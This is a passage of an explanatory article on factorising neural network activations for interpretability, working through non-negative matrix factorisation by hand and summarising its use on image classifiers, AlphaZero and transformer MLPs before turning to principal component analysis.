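# Factorisation of neural network activations and the problem of channels whose role depends on context

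## Channels, positions and the table of activations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by weights set during training, then passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations in the middle of a network, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they represent and how the network uses them.

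Matrix factorisation replaces a large table of activations with a small number of recurring patterns and a record of how strongly each pattern occurs in each place. The result is easiest to interpret when each column of the table, which represents one unit, has a single stable meaning, but many columns do not. A unit may respond to a cat in one part of a picture and to a car in another. It may also respond identically in two places but raise the network's final score in one and lower it in the other.

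### From a block to a table

Convolutional image networks run the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on the image classifier GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), therefore treats a layer's output as a three-dimensional block. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or detector. Each cell holds one activation. A slice at one channel maps where that detector responded, for instance where it found floppy ears. A slice at one position is a vector, a list of numbers that gives every detector's response to that patch of the image.

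A layer with a 14 by 14 grid of positions and 500 channels produces a block of 196 × 500 = 98,000 activations. Flattening the block stacks the 196 position vectors into the activation matrix A, with one row per position and one column per channel. This leaves every activation unchanged but loses the layout of the image. For example, the matrix does not record that the position in row 15 was directly below the position in row 1. The rows can be folded back into the grid afterwards to make a picture.

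A toy block with a 2 by 2 grid and three channels has a table of activations small enough to read. Suppose channel 1 responds to floppy ears, channel 2 to both fur and polished metal, and channel 3 to wheels.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, yield the same kind of table. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector per token at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the two components that update these vectors. Attention modules carry information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately,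 using the same weights for every token. Each token therefore corresponds to an image position, each coordinate of its vector corresponds to a channel, and A has one row per token.

The rows may come from one input or from many. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* factorises one image at a time, and its groups of channels and positions do not carry over to the next image. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead gathered MLP activations over a large number of tokens, so that one set of patterns had to serve them all. (They set out the table the other way round, with tokens as columns.)

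It also matters which of a transformer's vectors go into the table. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates a special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running vector that every component of a transformer reads from and adds to, has no such basis. If one rotated all its coordinates and adjusted the neighbouring weights to match, the network would behave identically. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single channel inside an MLP detects, though the answer may not be simple. A single coordinate of the residual stream may not detect anything meaningful, so a factorisation there has to look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of channels.

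### Why channels, positions and neurons are poor units

The obvious way to summarise the block is to total its activations by channel or by position. The channel totals in the toy table are 8, 6 and 6. They show that the ear detector responded strongly but not where, and the total for channel 2 combines its responses to fur and metal. The position totals are 3, 6, 4 and 7, which show where the layer responded most but not to what. The bottom right corner contains both an ear and a wheel, but its total of 7 identifies neither. Real explanations lose information in the same way. It is of some interest that a floppy-ear detector helped a network to recognise a Labrador, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats this finding as much more informative when it includes where the detector fired.

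Keeping every cell separate avoids the loss and produces far too much to read. A single layer has tens of thousands of cells, and even a list of its few hundred channels can overwhelm a reader. (The article calls each cell a neuron. Most later work uses "neuron" for a whole channel, particularly inside an MLP, and counts its responses at different tokens as activations of the same neuron.)

Redundancy makes a shorter description possible. Many channels rise and fall together, many neighbouring positions contain similar values, and many cells are close to zero. A group defined by both channel and position, such as forty channels at ten positions, can summarise more of the table than any slice along one axis.

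### The general form A ≈ HW

Matrix factorisation finds such groups by approximating A as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ HW

If A has n positions and d channels, W has k rows and d columns. Each row of W is a factor, a recurring pattern of channel weights. H has n rows and k columns, and its entries are coefficients: the entry for position p and factor f gives the strength of that factor at that position. The number k, the rank, is how many factors the user allows. Written out for a single cell, the approximation is

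A(p, c) ≈ H(p, 1)·W(1, c) + … + H(p, k)·W(k, c)

so the activation of channel c at position p is a sum over factors, each contributing its strength at the position times its weight on the channel.

Two factors reproduce the toy table exactly. Factor 1 is the dog pattern (2, 1, 0) and factor 2 is the car pattern (0, 1, 3).

| Position | Coefficient of factor 1 | Coefficient of factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
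| Top left | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right row is 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3), which matches the table. Channel 2 has a weight in both factors, so its activation of 2 in that corner is the sum of 1 from the dog and 1 from the car. Reshaping a column of H back into the grid gives a heat map of where its factor occurs, and the matching row of W gives the channels that make up that factor.

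Real tables do not factor exactly, so the usual procedure picks H and W to minimise the sum of squared differences between A and HW, leaving some of A unexplained. With k = 6, the layer's 98,000 activations are reduced to 196 × 6 coefficients and 6 × 500 weights, 4,176 numbers in all, and a reader has six components to interpret. A larger k explains more of A but adds components to interpret. Shafran and colleagues tried values of k from 100 to 400 on language models.

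The equation does not restrict the entries of H and W, and methods differ mainly in the constraints they add. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) presents principal component analysis, k-means clustering and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF, which allows no negative entries in H or W) as the same approximation problem under different constraints.

### Polysemantic channels and superposition

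A channel is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and reports finding no subtle property that the cats and cars share. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has channels by storing them along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features into two channels and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored additional ones at angles to each other. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31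 along each neighbouring direction. This interference does little harm when neighbouring features seldom occur together, and a ReLU can filter out small errors. Superposition makes polysemantic channels unavoidable, but polysemantic channels do not imply superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which channels became polysemantic although there were enough of them for every feature, and they class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. If this hypothesis is right, no method limited to as many factors as channels can recover every feature, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out.

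### Gradient and attribution

An activation measures how strongly a channel responded, but not how much that response affected the output. Estimating the effect requires the gradient, which is the rate at which a chosen output changes as the activation rises and everything else at that layer stays fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

Attribution estimates how much an activation contributed to the chosen output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the simplest of many versions, which multiplies the activation by the gradient. For example, two channels at one position might affect the network's score for "Labrador". If the first has activation 4 and gradient 0.5, its attribution is 2. If the second has activation 1 and gradient 3, its attribution is 3, which is larger even though its activation is only a quarter of the first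 channel's. Attributions of this kind can be added, so the two channels together have an attribution of 5. A negative gradient makes the attribution negative, which means the activation counted against the output.

The calculation treats the network as linear around its current state, so it can be badly wrong where the network is nonlinear. Suppose an output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, yet setting the activation to zero would lower the output by 1. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such first-order approximations are sometimes poor, and that some gradient-based methods have returned attributions that did not depend on the model at all. The direct alternative is to change an activation, run the network again and measure the difference. Each test needs its own run,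 so testing thousands of channels takes a great deal of computation. Gradients remain in use largely because one backward calculation covers all the channels.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares gradient predictions with measured effects for the units of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It also distinguishes both quantities from the scores researchers use to find units associated with a behaviour. A unit can be more strongly associated with a behaviour than another unit yet have a smaller effect.

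Activations, gradients and attributions each form a table of the same shape, and researchers can factorise any of the three. Activations are suited to finding what the network detected, gradients to finding what would change its behaviour, and attributions to finding what caused its present behaviour.

### Input role and output role

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between what causes a network component to activate and what happens after it does. For a channel at a given position, these are its input role and its output role. Both roles are clear for the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1. These detectors respond to curved boundaries at a particular angle, which the network finds by combining simpler line and curve detectors. Later layers use them to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

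In a transformer's MLP the two roles depend on separate weights. Leaving out constant terms, channel i computes

activation = σ(kᵢ · h)

where h is the vector arriving at the token, kᵢ is the channel's reading weights, and σ is the nonlinear function. The channel then adds its activation times a second vector, vᵢ, to the residual stream. The vector kᵢ settles what the channel detects and vᵢ settles what it writes. Nothing in the architecture obliges the two to resemble each other.

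Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 language models and measured the cosine similarity between the direction each channel detects and the direction it writes. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Channels near 1 strengthen the direction they detect, channels near −1 remove it, and channels near 0 write something else. In all 12 models, the median was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. What a channel detects is therefore a poor guide to what it writes unless one also knows how the two directions relate.

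These models use gated channels. Each channel has two sets of reading weights, which produce two readings. The channel passes one reading, the gate, through the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other reading. When the gate's reading is 3, a second reading of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and a second reading of −2 gives about −5.7. The same channel therefore adds its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtracts it in another.

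Work on sparse autoencoders has found a similar gap for directions made up of many channels. Automated systems often label a direction by the texts that activate it most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that such labels failed to capture the direction's effect on the model's output. Labels drawn from the words that the direction promotes captured it better, and combining the two did best when the tests covered both what activates a direction and how it affects the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes directions that steer attention rather than promote words, by altering what a token's position attends to or how strongly it draws attention from later positions.

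A channel's output role can also change between contexts while its input role stays the same. This is the main question of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which cites earlier experiments where pushing a model along a fixed direction had effects that varied with the prompt and sometimes opposed the intended effect. For example, a channel may have an activation of 4 at two positions, with a gradient of 0.5 at one and −0.5 at the other. Its attributions are then 2 and −2, but A contains 4 in both rows.

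## Non-negative matrix factorisation, step by step

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in H or W, so each factor can only add to the activations at a position and cannot cancel what another contributes. Factors from principal component analysis (PCA) contain both positive and negative entries, which partly cancel when the factors are combined. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, say this cancellation makes a single PCA factor hard to interpret.

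The non-negativity constraint can reduce accuracy, because a method that allows negative numbers can always match a table at least as closely with the same number of factors. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that the groups from NMF nevertheless seemed more independent and more meaningful than those found without the constraint, though this was an impression from use rather than a measurement.

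### The objective and the update rules

NMF looks for the H and W that minimise the squared error

‖A − HW‖² = the sum, over every position p and channel c, of [A(p, c) − (HW)(p, c)]²

subject to H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0. If W is fixed, finding the best H is a convex problem: every local minimum is also a global one, so an algorithm cannot settle on a poor answer. The same holds for W when H is fixed. It does not hold for the two together, so most algorithms improve H and W in turn.

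Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a pair of rules simple enough to apply by hand. They put each data point in a column. With positions in rows, as here, the rules become

H(p, f) ← H(p, f) × (AWᵀ)(p, f) / (HWWᵀ)(p, f)

W(f, c) ← W(f, c) × (HᵀA)(f, c) / (HᵀHW)(f, c)

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. In the rule for H, the numerator measures how well the real activations at position p match factor f, and the denominator measures how well the current reconstruction matches it. If the reconstruction contains too little of the factor, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows. If it contains too much, the coefficient shrinks. When HW equals A exactly, every ratio is 1 and nothing changes.

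The rules are a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the error. Ordinary gradient descent would add a step size times (AWᵀ − HWWᵀ)(p, f) to H(p, f), which could make it negative. Lee and Seung gave each entry its own step size, H(p, f) / (HWWᵀ)(p, f). Substituting this into the ordinary rule cancels the old value and leaves the multiplication above. A non-negative number times a ratio of non-negative numbers stays non-negative, so the constraint does not have to be enforced separately.

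Lee and Seung proved that these steps never raise the error, even though they are not small and large steps in gradient descent can overshoot. For the current H, they constructed a simpler bowl-shaped function that equals the error at that point and is nowhere below it. The update moves H to the minimum of this function, where its value is no higher than at the starting point. The error at the new H is no higher than that value, so it cannot exceed the error at the old H.

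### A table worked by hand

Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to curves, fur and wheels, and the table covers four positions.

| Position | Curve | Fur | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The curve channel is active at every position, together with the fur channel at positions 1 and 2 and the wheel channel at positions 3 and 4. With k = 2, the factors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) reproduce the table exactly.

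| Position | Coefficient of (1, 1, 0) | Coefficient of (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The curve channel has a weight of 1 in both factors. Its activation is 2 at positions 1 and 3, but the factorisation assigns all of it to the fur factor at position 1 and to the wheel factor at position 3. Since the curve activation is the same at both positions, the difference comes entirely from the other channels active there.

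The update rule finds these coefficients gradually. At position 1, with both factors already correct and both coefficients set to 1, the reconstruction is (2, 1, 1), while the real row is (2, 2, 0). Multiplying each row by the fur factor, channel by channel, and adding the results gives 4 for the real row and 3 for the reconstruction, so the fur coefficient is multiplied by 4/3 and rises to about 1.33. The same calculation with the wheel factor gives 2 and 3, so the wheel coefficient falls to about 0.67. A second round gives coefficients of 1.6 and 0.5. The squared error at this position drops from 2 to 0.89 and then to 0.42 as the coefficients move towards 2 and 0. Because each update is a multiplication, the wheel coefficient approaches zero without reaching it, and any entry that starts at exactly zero stays there.

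With k = 1, all four positions must share one factor. The best choice is (2, 1, 1), with coefficients 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

| Position | Curve | Fur | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The squares of the original activations add up to 20 and the squared errors add up to 5, so a quarter of the table's squared size is lost. The reconstruction reproduces the curve column exactly, so all of the error is in the fur and wheel columns. The two contexts have merged into a single pattern of curves with a little fur and a little wheel, which makes positions 1 and 3 identical.

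Raising k to 3 does not necessarily help. The two original factors still reproduce the table exactly, with the third unused, but so do three factors that each contain a single channel, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with H equal to A. Both solutions have zero error, but the second gives no information about which channels go together. The error is therefore a clearer sign that k is too small than that it is too large. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) describes the choice of rank as "usually rather tricky".

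### Starting points and hard problems

The result also depends on the starting values. Suppose the user asks for k = 2 but starts both factors at (2, 1, 1), with coefficients of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for each. The reconstruction is then the same as in the k = 1 solution, every ratio in the update rules is 1, and the updates change nothing. The error stays at 5, although zero is attainable. A small difference between the factors, with matching differences in their coefficients, would be enough for the updates to separate them, so in practice the factors start at different values. *CRAFT* reports that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, starts from a randomised calculation.

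Different starting values avoid this trap but do not guarantee the best answer. Lee and Seung thought it unrealistic to expect a global minimum and claimed only a local one. Without the sign constraint, the singular value decomposition (SVD), which also underlies PCA, finds the best approximation efficiently at any rank. It also gives the best NMF when k = 1, which confirms the loss of a quarter above. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that finding the best NMF is already strongly NP-hard at k = 2. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can find the best NMF for every table in a time that grows only polynomially with the table's size. The toy table avoids this difficulty because it has an exact factorisation. For any fixed k, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an exact factorisation exists, but tables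 of real activations almost never have one at a small k.

Because non-negative matrix factorisation is hard in the worst case, a low error on one run does not prove that no better factorisation exists, so it is sensible to compare several runs. Typical activation tables may not be hard to factorise.

### When the solution is unique

Two factorisations can also fit equally well and still differ. Some differences are harmless. Doubling a factor and halving its coefficients changes nothing, and neither does listing the factors in another order. Other differences change the interpretation. If Q is any invertible k by k matrix, then

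HW = (HQ)(Q⁻¹W)

and whenever HQ and Q⁻¹W contain no negative entries, they form a second factorisation with the same error.

For example, suppose fur and wheels always occur together to some extent, and the table contains only the rows (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2). The factors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) reproduce it, with coefficients (2, 1) for the first row and (1, 2) for the second. The two rows themselves also work as factors, with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1). There is no way to tell from the table alone whether each position combines two clean patterns or contains a single mixed one.

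The four-row table does not have this problem, because some positions contain only the fur factor and others only the wheel factor. Likewise, the fur channel has weight in only one factor, and the wheel channel only in the other. This property is called separability. According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), Donoho and Stodden introduced it into work on NMF. When both H and W are separable, an exact solution is unique apart from scale and order. The paper calls this a strong requirement that most data sets do not meet.

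A weaker requirement than separability, called the sufficiently scattered condition, is enough. With three factors, each position can be plotted as a point in a triangle by dividing its three coefficients by their total. A point at a corner has only one factor, a point on a side lacks one factor, and a point inside has all three. Separability requires a point at every corner. The weaker condition requires only that the region enclosed by the points contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, along with a technical condition that usually holds. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the points must at least touch every side. In practice, for each factor, the data must include positions where that factor is absent while the others vary.

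According to a theorem in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), an exact NMF is unique apart from scale and order if both H and W are sufficiently scattered and k is the smallest number of factors that could reproduce A even with negative entries allowed. A real layer's activations factor only approximately, so the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for them. It does suggest that inputs in which the patterns of interest sometimes occur separately are likely to help. If every dog in a set of pictures sits on grass, for example, NMF has little basis for putting dog and grass in different factors.

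### One image at a time: neuron groups

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used NMF to summarise what a layer of GoogLeNet detected in a single image. It called each factor, together with its coefficients, a neuron group. A notebook published with the article runs the full factorisation on a picture of a dog and a cat, using Lucid, a software library for visualising neural networks.

The notebook takes the activations of the layer mixed4d, flattens them into a table and runs scikit-learn's NMF with k = 6. It reshapes each column of H back into the grid to show where that group is active. It then sorts the groups from left to right by the horizontal position of their peaks. To show what a group detects, it generates an artificial image that activates the layer in the direction of the group's row of W.

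The notebook then estimates how much each group contributed to the scores for two classes. Group f contributes H(p, f) × W(f, c) to the activation at position p and channel c. The notebook multiplies this contribution by the gradient of the class score at that position and channel, then sums the results over the layer. It prints these attributions, rounded here:

| Group, from left to right | "Labrador retriever" | "Tiger cat" |
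|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

The two leftmost groups supported "Labrador retriever" and counted slightly against "tiger cat", while the two rightmost groups did the opposite. That would fit a picture with the dog on the left and the cat on the right. Group 3 counted against both classes and group 4 supported both, so not every group corresponds to one animal.

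However, each number is a total, so a group whose cells contributed +3 in one part of the picture and −2.3 in another would also come out at 0.7. NMF formed the groups from the activations alone. A later section covers factorising the attributions themselves and adjusting one layer's groups to fit another's.

The notebook fits W to the rows from one image, so the groups of channels it finds do not carry over to other images. A pattern absent from that image cannot become a factor, and two channels that happen to be active together in it will tend to be grouped even if they activate separately in other images.

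### Pooling images: Deep Feature Factorization

Collins and colleagues avoided the problem by stacking the activation tables of several images before factorising. Twenty images with 196 positions each would give a table of 3,920 rows. All twenty images then share one set of factors, and each column of H can be reshaped into twenty heat maps, one per image. A factor that highlights an elephant's legs in the first image can highlight legs in the others too. The images may differ in size, because only the number of channels has to match.

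They tested the method, Deep Feature Factorization, on small sets of photographs that each showed the same subject. The activations came from the deepest convolutional layer of an image classifier called VGG-19. For a set of gymnasts, the factors changed with k in a way that looked like a hierarchy:

- with k = 1, the factor covered most of the gymnast's body;
- with k = 2, it split into the midsection and the limbs;
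- with k = 3, arms and legs became more distinct;
- with k = 4, a new factor picked out the beam.

NMF is not designed to build such a hierarchy, since each value of k is fitted separately. Collins and colleagues warn that k = 1 may select the background instead of the subject, as expected if the background accounts for more of the squared activation.

To measure the match, they turned each factor's heat maps into masks by keeping the strongest quarter of the cells, then compared each mask with regions that people had outlined. The score was the area shared by both regions divided by the area covered by either, so 100% would mean a perfect match. With k = 1, the scores for whole subjects ranged from 41% to 65% across five sets of photographs. A separate step that sharpened the edges of the heat maps raised the scores to between 51% and 76%.

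These results are comparable with those of three specialised methods only on some sets, although Collins and colleagues describe them as comparable. With sharpening, Deep Feature Factorization scored 76% on elephants, against 75% for the best of the other methods, and 70% on pyramids, against 57%. It scored 52% on gymnasts, against 94%, and 51% on the Taj Mahal, against 91%. The gap was smaller in a larger test on 20 classes of object, where the method drew a correct box around the object in 42.9% of cases, or 43.5% with sharpening, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method.

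The scores for body parts were lower. With k = 3, the gymnasts' factors scored 38% for the torso and waist, 33% for the legs and 22% for the arms and head. This is partly because a deep layer's grid is too coarse to outline a limb precisely, and partly because of the labels. If the labels mark only the whole leg, two factors that divide it into thigh and ankle both score badly, even though the division may be real. The best k usually lay between 3 and 5, but Collins and colleagues recognise that it depends on the network, the layer, the images and how finely the images are labelled. They also repeated the fits from different starting values, and the scores varied between runs.

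Pooling also finds patterns that only some of the images contain. In a set of motorbike photographs, a factor for people appeared at k = 4, although only 60% of the pictures contained people. The factors matched recognisable parts even for subjects that the network had no class for, such as pyramids. They describe only one set of related photographs, however, and unrelated photographs would need many more factors.

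### Larger pools: AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied NMF to a network that had learned chess only by playing against itself. Each of the network's 20 blocks of layers outputs an 8 by 8 grid with 256 channels, or 16,384 activations. The grid matches the chessboard, so a position in the activation matrix is a square on the board. Stacking the activations for 10,000 boards gave a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each block. McGrath and colleagues extracted 36 factors from each block, 720 in all.

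W was fitted once on a large sample and can be reused. For a new board, one keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the new activations. With W fixed, the NMF problem is convex, so different starting values cannot lead to a worse fit. Because W does not change, factor 12 refers to the same combination of channels on every board, unlike a neuron group.

Some factors had a recognisable meaning. In the first block, one showed diagonal moves of up to three squares, only towards the upper right. Corresponding factors in later blocks covered longer moves, as expected in a convolutional network, where each step can spread information only to neighbouring squares. A factor in the third block appeared to count the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Another seemed to mark the current player's possible moves, with higher values for better moves.

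Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may have been the wrong number of factors, that some factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them to earlier blocks, or that positions in the activation grid may no longer correspond to squares on the board. The last possibility matters for any method that reshapes coefficients into a picture, because the architecture encourages a square's activations to represent that square and its surroundings but does not guarantee it.

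The successful interpretations are also provisional. They held on most of 50 randomly selected boards, but McGrath and colleagues would accept an interpretation as definitive only after a quantitative test, preferably one that changes the input and checks whether the factor responds as predicted.

### Explaining a classifier's decisions

A factor may be easy to recognise and still matter little to the network. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) checked how much of a classifier's behaviour the factors preserve. They replaced the activations A with their reconstruction HW, ran the rest of the network and compared the new predictions with the original ones. "Invertible" refers to reconstructing activations from factors, which can lose information.

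Zhang and colleagues preferred the last layer before a classifier averages its activations over the grid and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. At this layer, a factor's importance for a class is the sum of its channel weights, each multiplied by the class's weight for that channel. If the class "dog" gives the channels for curve, fur and wheel weights of 0.5, 1 and −1, the fur factor (1, 1, 0) has an importance of 1.5 and the wheel factor (1, 0, 1) has an importance of −0.5. These values are the same at every position and in every image, as is the effect of one extra unit in a given channel on a class score. Earlier layers lack this property, so they had to average the estimated importance over many images there, even though the importance could vary from one image to another.

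They fitted separate factors for each class and compared NMF with PCA and k-means clustering, which assigns every position to exactly one group. For k from 5 to 50, PCA preserved the predictions best and clustering worst. NMF came close to PCA, but the gap widened as k rose. When they classified from the reconstruction with k of at least 30, accuracy fell by 2 to 5% with either PCA or NMF. The reconstruction preserved less at k = 5 or 10, where there are few enough factors for a reader to look at them all.

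Zhang and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the factors. In a study with 157 participants, each trial showed an image with one area highlighted and five candidate factors, each illustrated with examples. Participants had to choose the factor that matched the area, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
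| ResNet50, general photographs | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, general photographs | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, which supports the impression reported two years earlier in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Its advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3, but each of the nine groups had only about 17 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In most comparisons, participants rated their confidence and the quality of the explanations about equally for all three methods, even when they were much less accurate with PCA. These ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether participants had recognised the pattern.

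CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, starts with the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because it aims to explain the network, not the correct labels. It cuts random crops from these images, averages each crop's activations over the grid and factorises the resulting table, which has one row per crop. Fel and colleagues object that factorising individual grid positions, as Zhang and colleagues did, can produce one factor for grass at the top of a picture and another for grass at the bottom. NMF does not use a row's position in the image, so any such split must reflect differences in the activations. Averaging over a crop removes some of these differences but also discards the locations, so CRAFT has to recover them by calculating how each coefficient depends on the image's pixels.

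When a factor seems to be a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the parts. In one test of this step, people saw five crops and had to find the one that did not belong. Splitting the factors raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among people without a machine learning background. The rise from 70% to 75% among experts was not statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the smaller group produced by the split, both experts and non-experts chose the smaller group about three-quarters of the time.

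To rank the factors by importance, CRAFT multiplies their coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations and runs the rest of the network. A factor's total Sobol index is the share of the resulting variation in the output that involves that factor, alone or in combination with others. This avoids the noise in gradients and captures interactions between factors, but it requires many runs. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential factors appeared to be dirt and ski pants, both common in the network's pictures of people shovelling.

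Fel and colleagues also measured whether such explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied images, the network's decisions and the explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

| Task | CRAFT | Best heat-map method | Earlier concept method (ACE) |
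|---|---|---|---|
| Find a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Learn how a network tells leaves apart | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Understand confusions between kit foxes and red foxes | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the first task, which concerned the classifier's bias, CRAFT raised average accuracy from about 62% to 94%. In the second, it was barely ahead of the heat maps, which show only where a network's evidence lies. In the third, which concerned the classifier's subtler mistakes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, and no other method helped either.

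### The need for non-negative activations

All these applications use layers with non-negative activations, usually because a ReLU has just set the negative values to zero. Each AlphaZero block adds new information to the previous block's output, much as a transformer's components add to the residual stream, but then applies a ReLU to the sum. A transformer doesn't apply a ReLU to its residual stream, which contains both positive and negative values.

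Many transformer MLPs also have negative activations. The gated channel described earlier reached −5.7 in one context and 5.7 in another. NMF can approximate the positive value, but the closest it can get to −5.7 is zero, which leaves a squared error of about 32 in that cell however large k is. Setting negative values to zero beforehand would hide the error, but the information in the sign would still be lost. One alternative is semi-NMF, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative weights in the factors.

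## What changes with other constraints, from principal components to sparse autoencoders

Several methods use the same approximation, A ≈ HW, and differ only in the constraints they place on H and W. These constraints determine which of the many equally good factorisations a method returns and whether a channel such as the curve detector contributes to one factor or several.

| Method | Coefficients (H) | Factors (W) | Number of factors |
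|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Any sign, uncorrelated | Any sign, at right angles | At most the number of channels |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Any sign, uncorrelated, as non-Gaussian as possible | Any sign | At most the number of channels |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | Usually far fewer than the channels |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Any sign | Usually far fewer than the channels |
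| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Non-negative, only a few above zero at each position | Any sign | Usually several times the number of channels |

### Principal component analysis

In PCA, the first factor, or component, is the single pattern that reproduces the most of the table. Each later component reproduces as much as possible of what remains and must be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

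The earlier table of curves, fur and wheels has the rows (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 1). PCA normally starts by subtracting each channel's average, a step known as centring. Without centring, the components of this table are proportional to (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1).

| Position | Coefficient of (2, 1, 1) | Coefficient of (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
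| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Two components reproduce the table exactly, as two NMF factors did. At position 3, for example, (2, 1, 1) − (0, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 2). The squares of the table's entries sum to 20, of which (2, 1, 1) accounts for 15 and (0, 1, −1) for the other 5.

However, (0, 1, −1) is a contrast rather than a part. Its coefficient is positive where there is fur and negative where there are wheels, but no position contains "fur minus wheels". The two components are the sum and difference of the NMF factors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so a reader has to recombine them to get back to fur and wheels.

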